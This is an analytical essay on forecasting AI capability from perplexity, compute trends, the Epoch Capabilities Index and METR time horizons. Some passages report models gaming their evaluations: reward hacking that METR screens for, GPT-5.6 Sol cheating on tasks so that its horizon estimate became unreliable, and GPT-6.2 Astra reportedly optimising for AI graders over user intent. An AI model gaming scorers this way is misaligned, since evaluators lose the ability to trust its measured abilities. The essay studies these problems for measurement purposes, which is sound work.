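*Can we use past progress to extrapolate when we'll build smarter-than-human AI?*, on the website of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, grants that steady trend lines often continue for another year or two. But it makes the usual objection that no one knows what level of perplexity corresponds to what level of chess playing, let alone to dangerous abilities, until someone builds the model and tests it. Pachocki largely concedes this, writing that it was not clear in advance that these abilities would appear at these scores and that he does not know what the next ones will be. The right-hand column of the table therefore records only abilities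 that have already been observed, and filling in the next row would take a guess. Companies could still use a limit based on perplexity to decide when to run more tests, even if it could not help them decide what to test for.

OpenAI's perplexity data also leave out much of the progress in capability. The blogger thezvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that scores changed little in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Time horizons rose from minutes to hours over the same period. Most of that progress came from post-training and from models that write out their reasoning, so perplexity did not capture it. The scores began to fall quickly again in 2026, which OpenAI attributes mostly to long-term investment in research and compute. Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI scaling, suspects that the shape of the graph is partly an artefact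 of measurement. OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens after GPT-4, and it is unclear whether the graph corrects for this.

Comparisons between companies are harder still, since each uses its own test text. Microsoft could report a comparable figure, 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model, only because OpenAI shared its test set and both use the same tokens. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*, researchers at Google DeepMind said a low score does not prove a model is accurate.

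The floor, *E* in the scaling law, is also unknown. If it is 0.3, a 0.08 fall in the score removes 12% of the avoidable error when the score starts at 0.99 and 17% when it starts at 0.76. If the floor is 0.6, the same two falls remove 21% and 50%. A flattening perplexity line could therefore mean that progress has slowed or that models are close to the floor, where a small gain removes a larger share of the avoidable error.

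### Three forecasts built on compute

Forecasters who want a date for a major change have to decide how much compute is enough. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the foundation Open Philanthropy, used biology to estimate when developers could afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Her six "biological anchors" are estimates of the compute this would take, ranging from the computation a human brain has performed by adulthood to the computation of evolution as a whole. She compared them with a forecast of effective compute based on trends in the price of compute, spending and algorithmic efficiency. Her median date was around 2050, and in 2022 she moved it to 2040.

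Also in 2022, Epoch AI replaced her forecast of available compute with a trend line in which growth slows. Compute had doubled about every 6 months since 2010, and the researchers assumed it would return to its historical doubling time of about 20 months, reasoning that such fast growth cannot outpace the economy forever. They gave a 75% weight to a reversion date about 8 years away, 20% to 12 years and 5% to 18 years. They then simulated 10,000 paths in which the growth rate gradually fell to the slower one. Compute reached the median anchor, about 2 × 10³⁴ FLOP, in August 2046, with a 95% interval from 2039 to 2060. The researchers called this a projection, not a prediction, and left out algorithmic efficiency.

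Training compute has so far grown faster than projected. The central estimate for 2025 was 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, with a range up to 1.4 × 10²⁶. Grok 4 used more than three times the top of that range, though part of the gap may depend on which month of 2025 the projection refers to. If compute kept growing fivefold a year, the largest training run in 2030 would use around 10³⁰ FLOP, compared with the projected 5 × 10²⁸.

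Leaving out efficiency matters more than the gap in compute. Cotra's anchors assume 2020 methods, so five years of efficiency gains multiply Grok 4's compute by 243 if efficiency triples each year, or by 100,000 if it grows tenfold. If the compute and efficiency trends both continued, effective compute would pass the median anchor around the start of 2030 in the first case and early in 2027 in the second. It would already have passed the smallest anchor, roughly 10²⁹ FLOP, which the projection reaches in 2030 when efficiency is left out. Transformative AI has not arrived, so either that anchor was too low or efficiency gains measured on existing abilities do not carry over to new ones, and the calculation can't show which.

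A year later Epoch AI published the Direct Approach, which derives the compute requirement from a scaling law instead of from biology. It estimates how long a model's text must be before a judge can tell it from an expert's. An ideal judge gathers evidence with every token at a rate equal to the model's error above the floor *E*, so the judge needs more text when the error is smaller. Human judges are slower, by a median estimate of 53 times in an internal poll. A typical scientific paper is about 5,600 tokens long, so a model would need to fool the ideal judge for only about 105 tokens to pass off a whole paper as human work. The scaling law converts the error this allows into FLOP.

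This gives an upper limit, since there may be ways to automate research that need less compute than imitating it word for word. The researchers therefore lowered their estimates by a factor they chose themselves. They combined the result with trends in spending, chips and efficiency, and got a median date of 2029 for transformative AI, with a 57% chance by 2030 and 85% by 2050. The 10th percentile was 2025, which has passed without transformative AI.

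The forecast's spending assumptions have held up. It assumed that the largest training run cost $61 million in 2023 and that spending would grow 146% to 246% a year, which implies $370 million to $730 million by 2025. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 cost about $500 million. The forecast's figure for efficiency gains, taken from computer vision, was about 2.5-fold a year before adjustment, well below Epoch AI's current best guess of tenfold. A higher figure would give an earlier date in the same model. The date also depends on how far a human judge falls short of an ideal one. Epoch AI had no reliable data on this factor and called it perhaps the most subjective in the model.

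### Supply limits

For training compute to keep growing fivefold a year, developers need chips, buildings, electricity and money to grow with it. Epoch AI estimates that the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter now grows 2.5-fold a year, down from about sixfold in 2023. While training runs keep getting longer, the hardware used by the largest run grows about 3.6-fold a year, so that run's share of new chip supply doubles roughly every two years. Once runs stop getting longer, the share would double every year if compute kept growing fivefold.

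The leading companies have grown faster than the industry by taking a larger share of its output. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* argues that the top companies can still increase their share, because others hold much of the world's AI compute, but that they may run out of room to do so within a few years. Their growth would then depend on total production. Companies' capital spending on AI is already approaching $1 trillion a year, and speeding that up would take what Epoch AI calls dramatic economic changes. If the cost of a training run grew 3.5-fold a year from Grok 4's, a single run would cost about $260 billion by mid-2030.

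Power and construction delay growth in compute more than they cap it. The largest AI data centres draw close to a gigawatt, roughly what a million American homes use, and one of that size takes about two years to build. Most of what developers will train on in late 2028 is therefore already being built or planned. The largest known site, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the capacity of 1.5 million H100s, the Nvidia chip that analysts use as a unit. Meta's Hyperion is due to reach 3.7 million by January 2028. At that rate the largest single site grows about 2.2 times a year, so developers will have to train across several sites to keep up with fivefold growth. Memory could also be a bottleneck. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make almost all of the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and a shortage would hold up finished chips even if factories made enough processors.

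Epoch AI's overview still describes the trends as set to continue through 2030, but OpenAI's spending forecasts, reported by The Information in September 2025, imply that its compute growth will slow from about 2028.

### If compute growth slows

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, worked out what such a slowdown would do to time horizons. Their model has two equations. In the first, the time horizon *Y* depends on effective compute, which is algorithmic efficiency *A* times training compute *C*:

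*Y* = *F*(*AC*).

In the second, efficiency improves through experiments, which use compute *E* (here not the error floor of the scaling law):

d*A*/d*t* ∝ *A*^(1−β) *E*^λ.

The exponent on *A* allows for ideas becoming harder to find. When *E* grows at a steady rate, the growth rate of *A* settles at λ/β times that rate. Both sources of progress then depend on compute, and the horizon's growth rate is proportional to the growth rate of total research compute, so halving compute growth halves horizon growth.

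The researchers checked this on two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models within each family differ in size but share the same methods. Horizons rose with compute along roughly the same straight line on logarithmic scales, and a common slope explained 91% of the variation, or 95% after a correction for how the smaller and larger models had been trained. The estimated slope of about 0.45 means that ten times the training compute multiplies the horizon by about 2.8 if methods stay the same. The line flattened somewhat at the highest levels of compute.

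With OpenAI's projected compute, models reach a one-month horizon at 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. It is longer because models reach a one-month horizon later at that reliability, so more of the remaining doublings fall in the slow period. For example, if the doubling time rose from 7 months to 14, a milestone five doublings away would arrive about three years late, and one ten doublings away almost six years late.

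The delays are longer if the curve flattens as the data from the two families suggest, with a one-week horizon delayed by seven years instead of two. Adding human researchers to the second equation makes less difference, since halving compute growth still cuts horizon growth by 45%. The model excludes by assumption the case where AI systems do the research themselves and progress accelerates without more compute.

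The dates Whitfill and colleagues forecast are already less convincing than their claim that compute growth drives growth in time horizons. They started from a seven-month doubling time, but at the faster rates measured since 2023, models would reach a one-month horizon at 50% success before OpenAI's projected slowdown begins. The claim about compute is also uncertain, because compute and horizons both grew steadily from 2019 to 2025 and would look proportional whether or not one drove the other. The two model families are the main independent check, and METR has since found evidence that the recent acceleration at Anthropic did not come from compute.

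## Turning benchmark scores into one capability trend

A forecast based on compute needs a measure of what models can do. Benchmark scores are the obvious choice, because developers publish them with every new model. The simplest approach is to pick one benchmark, plot the best score at each date and fit a line through the points, but such a line rarely stays useful for more than a few years.

### Why a single benchmark makes a poor trend line

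A score cannot exceed 100%, so a straight line through rising scores eventually gives an impossible value. Scores also move slowly at both ends of the range. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* notes that OpenAI's early models GPT and GPT-2 would both get 0% on FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of very hard mathematics problems, although GPT-2 was much better. At the other end, a benchmark is saturated when models score so high that researchers can no longer use it to tell them apart. Epoch AI finds that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years.

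When Epoch AI launched Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath, in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of its 50 problems, according to the Chinese outlet QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). In September 2026, 14 months later, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, and the launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, describes the tier as saturated. Much of the rise took only a few months. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 was below 10% in early 2026, while Claude Fable 5, released that June, reached 88%.

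These scores do not all come from the same test. In June 2026 Epoch AI published a corrected Tier 4 with 43 problems, as part of an update addressing errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems (*FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*). Wrong answer keys would have lowered the early scores, but not by enough to explain the rise. If 42% of the original Tier 4 problems had been impossible to get right, an overall score of 5% would mean a score of only about 9% on the sound problems.

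ARC Prize, a foundation that tests AI systems on abstract puzzles, writes a new test when scores on the old one saturate. The best score on its first version, ARC-AGI-1, rose from 18% to 98.5% by late 2026, according to Globaia, a site that charts AI trends. ARC-AGI-2 used harder puzzles, and Journal du Net's *GPT-6 Astra vs Claude Fable 5.1* reports scores of 95% and 90% for the two models on that version. ARC-AGI-3 replaced the static puzzles with interactive environments in March 2026, when the best frontier model scored 0.5%, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). By September OpenAI was reporting 99.9%, although the score depends heavily on the harness. A line through the best scores on all three versions would have dropped steeply each time ARC Prize changed the test, even though the models kept improving.

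### How the Epoch Capabilities Index joins benchmarks

Old and new benchmarks overlap, because some models have taken both. The Epoch Capabilities Index uses this overlap to put all models on one scale, with the method from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. Each model *m* has a capability *C*, and each benchmark *b* has a difficulty *D* and a slope α. The expected score is

score(*m*, *b*) = σ(α_b (*C*_m − *D*_b)), where σ(*x*) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*x*)).

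The function σ is the logistic curve, an S-shape that rises from 0 to 1. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. A steep slope means the benchmark's questions are all about equally hard, so scores jump from low to high over a narrow range of capability. A shallow slope means the benchmark mixes easy and hard questions.

Suppose two models take two benchmarks and get these scores:

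| | Easy benchmark | Hard benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 73% | 12% |
| Model B | 88% | 50% |

Taking the logarithm of the odds of success, ln(score ÷ (1 − score)), undoes the logistic curve. Model A's log-odds are about 1 on the easy benchmark and −2 on the hard one, and model B's are 2 and 0. The scale has no natural zero or unit, so the forecaster has to choose them, here by giving the easy benchmark a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. Model A's capability is then 1 and model B's is 2. For the hard benchmark, α(1 − *D*) = −2 and α(2 − *D*) = 0, so its difficulty and slope are both 2.

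A third model takes only the hard benchmark and scores 88%. Its log-odds are 2, so 2(*C* − 2) = 2 and its capability is 3. The formula also gives its expected score on the easy benchmark, 95%. The three models' capabilities are 1, 2 and 3, which is steady progress. Their scores on the easy benchmark would be 73%, 88% and 95%, and a forecaster who saw only those would conclude that progress was slowing.

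Because the index uses log-odds, it also needs no logarithmic axis. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, each extra unit of capability multiplies a model's odds of success by e, about 2.7, so equal steps on the scale already represent equal multiplications of the odds. Moving from 90% to 95%, the gap between Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-2, requires the same increase in capability as moving from 50% to 68% on that benchmark. Growth in the index is therefore measured in points per year rather than as a doubling time.

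No set of values reproduces every real score exactly, so the researchers fitted the values by least squares, with a small penalty on extreme ones. They had 1,324 scores covering 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible pairs, and left out models with results on three benchmarks or fewer. They set the scale's zero at the difficulty of WinoGrande, a test of common sense. For the published index, Epoch AI rescales the results to put Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The paper's own estimates for those models were 1.81 and 2.65, so one unit on its scale equals about 24 index points.

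Describing each model with one number is a simplification, but it works better than one might expect. For benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the formula explained an average of 81% of the variation in scores. The researchers checked the capability estimates against METR's time horizons, which they had not used in the fit. The estimates explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon, while the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data explained a median of 62%. Six of those benchmarks did better than the combined estimate, but none of the six had more than 13 data points.

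### The trend since GPT-4

Using data from 1 September 2026, Epoch AI fitted one straight line to the record-setting models from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 and another to reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. The first line rises 6 points a year and the second, which starts in September 2024, rises 14. Epoch AI had earlier dated the speed-up to April 2024 and estimated the rate since then at about 15 points a year. The table compares each model's score with the line that applied when the model came out. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, and Globaia reported the last two models' scores, which come from later versions of the index.

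| Model | Release | Index score | Trend line at that date |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126 | 123 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130 | 131 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 143 | 141 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | 150 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162 | 162 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 166 | 165 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 174 | 168 |

The line was fitted to models released up to June 2026, so the last two rows test it on new data. GPT-6 Astra scored almost exactly on the line. Claude Fable 5.2 scored six points above it, about five months ahead of the trend and at the top of Epoch AI's 90% prediction interval. Refitting can move scores by a few points, which may explain part of that gap. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol went from 161 in the September data to 162 in Lee's.

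Epoch AI extended the line to 1 January 2027, where it reaches 170, with an interval from 166 to 176. Continuing the line to the end of November 2027 gives about 183, while adding a year's growth to Claude Fable 5.2's score of 174 gives 188. The 183 forecast assumes that the latest model's lead over the line is temporary, and the 188 forecast assumes that it is permanent, as in Farmer and Lafond's random walk. Both rely on less than two years of data, reach almost a year and a half past the last model in the fit, and assume that the line stays straight.

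A forecast of 183 means that the best model in late 2027 would be ahead of the best in late 2026 by somewhat more than half the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra. It does not identify any task that the new model could do and the old one could not. Interpreting a score in practice requires converting it back into expected results on particular benchmarks. OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, at its medium setting, has a score of 142. In Epoch AI's data, it solved 78% of the problems on a mock version of a competition for strong high-school mathematicians and 19% on an early version of FrontierMath. A model at 183 would score close to 100% on most of today's benchmarks, and a model at 190 would get about the same results. Epoch AI says that the index has no maximum, but nobody could measure a score of 183 precisely until harder benchmarks were added to the fit.

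The index also leaves out price, speed and how well a model handles ordinary work. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra have the two highest scores. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that its model did better on a test of professional work at about 5% of the cost per task. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested both models and four others on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

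### A forecast made in September 2024

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* backtests this kind of forecast by taking the trend in frontier capability at the start of September 2024 and extending it by a year. The forecast was slightly too low. The researchers attribute this to reasoning models, because every model that later set a record, including o1, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, was one. They deliberately chose a date close to the worst case, since OpenAI released its first reasoning models that month.

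The result is encouraging if a forecast made at such a bad moment was only a little off. But it is one forecast from one date, and the size of the miss depends on which models the line is fitted to. Epoch AI's later line for models without reasoning reaches only 138 in August 2025, when GPT-5 scored 150. That is 12 points too low, or about ten months of progress at the newer rate.

The researchers' forecast to October 2028 could be wrong in the same way. It would be too high if training compute grows more slowly, or too low if AI systems begin to speed up AI research. They estimate a rate of 0.55 units a year, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67. That is about 13 index points a year, with an interval of 11 to 16, which is consistent with the later measurement of 14. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because the two estimates use the same method and many of the same scores.

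### Faulty questions and training for the test

Errors in benchmarks carry over into any index built from them. In the worked example, suppose 5% of the questions on the hard benchmark have wrong answers in the key. A model that answers every other question correctly would score 95%, and the formula would estimate its capability at about 3.5 no matter how able it was. Small errors in a score affect the estimate most near the top of a benchmark. A rise from 50% to 51% on the hard benchmark adds 0.02 to the estimated capability, while a rise from 98% to 99% adds 0.35.

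SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix problems in real software, had both faulty questions and contaminated ones, meaning that models had seen the question or its answer during training. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, OpenAI audited 138 problems that models often failed, just over a quarter of the benchmark. At least 59.4% of them, about 82 problems or 16% of the benchmark, had tests that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI also found that frontier models had seen some of the problems in training. Epoch AI has rated the benchmark "Flawed" on its page since September 2026.

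Faulty tests hold down the scores of the best models, which flattens the trend. Contamination is more likely to steepen it, because developers train newer models on more recent text, which is more likely to include a benchmark's questions. Neither effect has a reliable size, and there is no reason to expect them to cancel out.

Developers can also train models to do well on the kinds of questions benchmarks contain. Epoch AI acknowledges that this makes its index overestimate some models, and sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, do it more. Closed models may therefore be further ahead than their scores indicate. Developers may also publish only their best results, so Epoch AI adds its own tests and independent leaderboards, but these don't correct for a model that was trained to do well on the benchmark. thezvi's *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart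 But Its Head Gets Dumb* describes GPT-6.2 Astra as very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly and poor at working out what the user wanted. This is one commentator's impression, but the model is one of the two at the top of the index.

A score may combine the work of more than one model. When safety filters stop Claude Fable 5 from answering, an evaluator can count the task as a failure or pass it to the older Claude Opus 4.8. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that this fallback handled roughly 8% of the tasks when the testing company Artificial Analysis ran its index. OpenAI compared GPT-6.2 Astra with Claude Fable 5.2 on a professional-work test whose leaderboard left out nine of the 122 tasks for Claude because a fallback model had done them.

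### Choosing the benchmarks and the unit

The models' ranking depends on which benchmarks are included in the fit. Lee reports that GPT-6 Astra leads Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 overall but trails it by 164 to 167 on software engineering. GPT-6 Astra's record 170 in mathematics raises its overall score. Anthropic's models tend to do better on programming benchmarks than their overall capability predicts, and worse on tests with images. The weights are partly arbitrary because the method uses each benchmark's average score, so splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its influence.

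The choice of benchmarks affects the slope too. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found a speed-up in the index, in time horizons and in a combined mathematics score. These three measures concentrate on mathematics and programming, where computers can easily check answers and developers can therefore train models by reinforcement learning. The paper found no speed-up in its fourth measure, WeirdML, a benchmark that gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, although WeirdML's record before reasoning models is only about a year long. The 14 points a year may therefore overstate progress on work that is harder to check.

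A model's score can also change after publication, because Epoch AI refits all models and benchmarks together whenever new results arrive. Globaia gives GPT-4 a score of 122, compared with 126 in Epoch AI's September data. Using the lower score raises average growth between March 2023 and November 2026 from 13 to 14 points a year. Leaving old scores unchanged would be worse. When Artificial Analysis re-scored only the newest models for version 5 of its index, Globaia stopped using the index because it could no longer show a trend going back to 2023. Anthropic keeps its own version of Epoch AI's index, so scores with the same name and scale may not be comparable.

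Index points have no meaning outside the index. Epoch AI designed the scale so that a rise from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150, but nobody can check this against anything in the world. The usual solution is to convert points into a time horizon. When Epoch AI launched the index, five points corresponded roughly to one doubling of METR's time horizon, so 14 points a year would mean a doubling about every four months. The conversion adds its own uncertainty. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* converts its forecast for October 2028 into a time horizon of 17 weeks, with a 95% interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks.

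## Measuring capability by the length of tasks

Kwa and colleagues proposed the time horizon in March 2025 because individual benchmarks saturate too quickly to compare GPT-2 with models released six years later. A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a skilled person two hours, though it is often misread as the time a model can work alone. METR finds that agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A long task has to be one connected piece of work. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems count as one-hour tasks, because a thousand people could each do one.

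### How METR estimates a time horizon

METR starts with a set of tasks, which in the first version numbered 170, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Sixty-six were single steps that take a programmer a few seconds, such as picking out the shell script from a list of four files. Another 97 came from HCAST, a collection of software tasks that take between one minute and 30 hours, and seven were eight-hour research problems in machine learning. For example, one task is to write a program that converts data from one format to another, which takes about an hour, and another is to speed up a program that tests trading strategies, which takes about eight.

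METR then times people on the tasks. It hires contractors with about five years' experience on average, gives them the same instructions and tools as the model, and asks them to finish as quickly as they can. Kwa and colleagues collected more than 800 attempts, which took 2,529 hours in total. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so a task that takes one person an hour and another person four hours counts as two hours. The researchers estimated the lengths of 21 tasks that nobody had timed.

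Only 286 of 558 human attempts on the longer tasks succeeded. Leaving out the failures probably makes hard tasks look shorter than they are, since people who failed might have needed much more time. However, METR thinks the contractors it timed took longer than professionals doing similar work, who already know the project.

Next, the model attempts every task inside a harness. METR ran about eight attempts per task for the original paper and now runs six. Each attempt counts as a success or a failure. If a task has a continuous score, an attempt succeeds when it reaches a level set by human performance. METR also checks for reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by exploiting the scoring rules instead of doing the work. Software flags suspicious attempts, and several people review them.

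Finally, METR fits a curve to each model's results. The formula is

*p*(*t*) = σ(β (ln *h* − ln *t*)),

where *p* is the probability of success, *t* is the time the task takes people, and σ is the same S-shaped function that the Epoch Capabilities Index uses. Human time replaces the index's estimated difficulty. The fit finds two numbers for each model. One is *h*, the 50% horizon, because a task of length *h* makes the bracket zero and σ(0) is one half. The other is β, which sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Some tasks are variants of one another, so METR gives each less weight, and a family of four similar tasks counts as much as two unrelated ones.

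### The slope and the 80% horizon

METR also publishes an 80% horizon, the length of task at which the curve passes 80%. The function σ equals 0.8 when its input is ln 4, so

80% horizon = *h* ÷ 4^(1/β).

The slope alone therefore decides how far apart the two horizons are. Here are three imaginary models with the same 50% horizon of two hours:

| Slope β | 80% horizon | Success on 30-minute tasks | Success on 8-hour tasks |
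|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60 minutes | 94% | 6% |
| 1 | 30 minutes | 80% | 20% |
| 0.6 | 12 minutes | 70% | 30% |

The model with the shallowest curve is the best of the three at eight-hour tasks and the worst at half-hour tasks.

Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, which corresponds to slopes between 1 and about 0.8. Claude Opus 4.5 had a much wider gap, with a slope of roughly 0.6. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*, METR first put its 50% horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, a record, and its 80% horizon at 27 minutes, about the same as older models'. The model may really have been uneven, or the few long tasks in the set may have happened to suit it.

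*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) raises the possibility of a simpler curve. If an agent had the same chance of failing for each minute of human work a task required, its success rate would halve at regular intervals, for example from 50% on two-hour tasks to 25% on four-hour tasks. The 80% horizon would then always be about a third of the 50% horizon (ln 0.8 ÷ ln 0.5 ≈ 0.32). In METR's fitted curves, it is a smaller fraction.

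The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis also object to the 50% bar, among other things, in *The latest AI scaling graph* (2025). They find it odd to rate a system by the problems it gets right only half the time. METR's main reply is that the bar hardly affects the pace. In the original data, the 80% horizon doubled every 204 days and the 50% horizon every 207. If the 80% horizon is five times shorter, it therefore reaches a given length about 16 months after the 50% horizon does.

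A model with a 50% success rate may consistently succeed at some tasks and fail at others. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Users who learned which tasks are in the first group could rely on the model for those.

The reply is weaker for work that needs near-certain success. METR expects the trend at 99% to be similar, but says that measuring it would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and that a few broken tasks could distort the result. For a model with a 40-hour horizon at 50%, the formula gives a 99% horizon of 24 minutes if the slope is 1 and about one minute if the slope is 0.6, so it is little help here.

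### From two seconds to sixteen hours

METR has revised the series several times. The table gives 50% horizons, with 95% intervals in brackets for the newer version.

| Model | Released | First version | Version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds | not re-estimated |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes (1.6–6.9) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 56 minutes | 60 minutes (32–106) |
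| o3 | April 2025 | 94 minutes | 121 minutes (74–201) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes (117–480) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes (170–729) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | | 12 hours (5–66) |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 2026 | | at least 16 hours |

The original paper gave o3 110 minutes, and METR's later figure for the same version is 94.

Version 1.1, from January 2026, had 228 tasks. METR added 73 tasks. It removed 15 others and changed 53, mostly because a description was confusing, a task was easy to cheat on or the scoring had errors. The number of tasks that take people at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31, which narrowed the uncertainty at the top of the range. The upper limit for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times.

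METR also moved to different software for running the tests. On the old tasks, this change alone lowered the estimate for o3 from 94 minutes to 78 and raised the estimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 122 to 164. Only the drop for o3 was larger than chance would explain. METR attributes most of the revisions to the new tasks and to random variation.

On 3 March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its regularisation, a penalty that keeps a fit from producing extreme values. In the table, only the figures for Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview include the correction.

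By then METR was running out of tasks that were hard enough. Timothy B. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, explains that METR needs tasks that a model fails as well as tasks that it solves, because the failures set the upper limit of the estimate. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a post by a METR researcher, counts 19 software tasks in the set that take people more than eight hours, and Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. David Rein of METR called the measurement "extremely noisy". The interval for the model's time horizon, 5 to 66 hours, covers 3.7 doublings, or about 11 months of progress at the fastest rate in METR's January figures.

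In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of at least 16 hours, and posted a notice that higher measurements were unreliable. A lower limit is of little use for fitting a trend line, because models with true horizons of 17 hours and 100 hours would both be reported as "at least 16 hours".

The horizon may also have understated what agents could do with very clear instructions. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* points to agents that wrote a web browser or a C compiler, or adapted a very large game to run on another system, work that would take people weeks or months. The results were imperfect but better than expected from the measured horizons. The post also argued that by the end of 2026 agents would probably fail at 24-hour tasks less than half the time.

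### How cheating changed one estimate

METR had more difficulty measuring OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which it tested in June 2026. The model cheated in some of its attempts, and METR estimated its 50% horizon at either 11 hours or over 270 hours, depending on how it treated the attempts in which the model cheated. METR said its figures for the model were not robust. The two estimates are 4.6 doublings apart, while the ends of Claude Opus 4.6's interval are 3.7 doublings apart.

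Such a large gap does not require much cheating, because when the curve is shallow, a modest change in success rate produces a huge change in horizon. With a slope of 0.6, as for Claude Opus 4.5, a model with an 11-hour horizon succeeds on half of 11-hour tasks, and a model with a 270-hour horizon succeeds on 87% of them. If a model cheated in a little over a third of its attempts at 11-hour tasks, counting those attempts as successes instead of failures would be enough to raise its horizon from 11 hours to 270.

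Neither way of counting cheating attempts is right. Cheating shows that the model could beat the scorer, not that it could do the work. But counting it as a failure assumes that the model would have failed if it had tried honestly, which nobody knows. The upper figure of 270 hours is also far beyond the longest task in the original set, which took 30 hours, so it reflects the shape of the fitted curve more than anything METR observed.

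### Human time as a measure of difficulty

Marcus and Davis praise the care METR took with its problems, but call the premise flawed. They mainly object to measuring a problem's difficulty by the time an expert needs to solve it. They mock a claim, then popular on social media, that AI would soon handle most messy tasks longer than an hour, by noting that models still had trouble with the letters in "strawberry", which takes a person seconds. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* similarly points out that some tasks in spatial reasoning or everyday physics are easy for people and hard for AI, while AI can quickly do other tasks that would take people an extremely long time.

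METR can reply that human time only needs to track difficulty on the tasks in its set. Kwa and colleagues found that the logarithm of human time explained about 80% of the variation in models' success rates, averaged across models. Different models also tended to succeed on the same tasks, with an average correlation of 0.73.

The statisticians Drew Nguyen and William Fithian tested more strictly whether tasks that take humans longer are also harder for AI in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. Difficulty for AI rose with human time much as METR assumes, except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it stayed flat. Their revised horizons better predicted results on data left out of the fit. They suggest that METR publish diagnostic plots beside each horizon to show where human time is a poor guide to difficulty for AI.

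When Kwa and colleagues applied the same method to SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairs to real software, horizons doubled about every 70 days, compared with every 143 days for models from the same period on METR's own tasks. One possible cause is that the times for SWE-bench Verified were estimates for an engineer who already knew the software, and these may underestimate the time for easy tasks more than for hard ones. Errors in human time that vary with difficulty can change the slope of the trend as well as its level.

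The objection does count against reading the horizon as a measure of general ability. METR accepts this and expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. A model's 12-hour horizon on software tasks is therefore weak evidence of the length of legal or medical tasks it could finish.

### Clean tasks and a small group of people

Nathan Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that METR's graph has almost no bearing on whether AI will replace knowledge workers. He objects that the tasks are unrealistic, and quotes METR's own list of how they differ from real work. Software scores every task, which rules out much that depends on judgement. No task involves cooperating or competing with other agents, few require careful use of a limited resource, and few carry a heavy penalty for mistakes. He also objects that the human completion times come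 from a very small, biased sample of METR's peers, a problem he says METR has been less open about.

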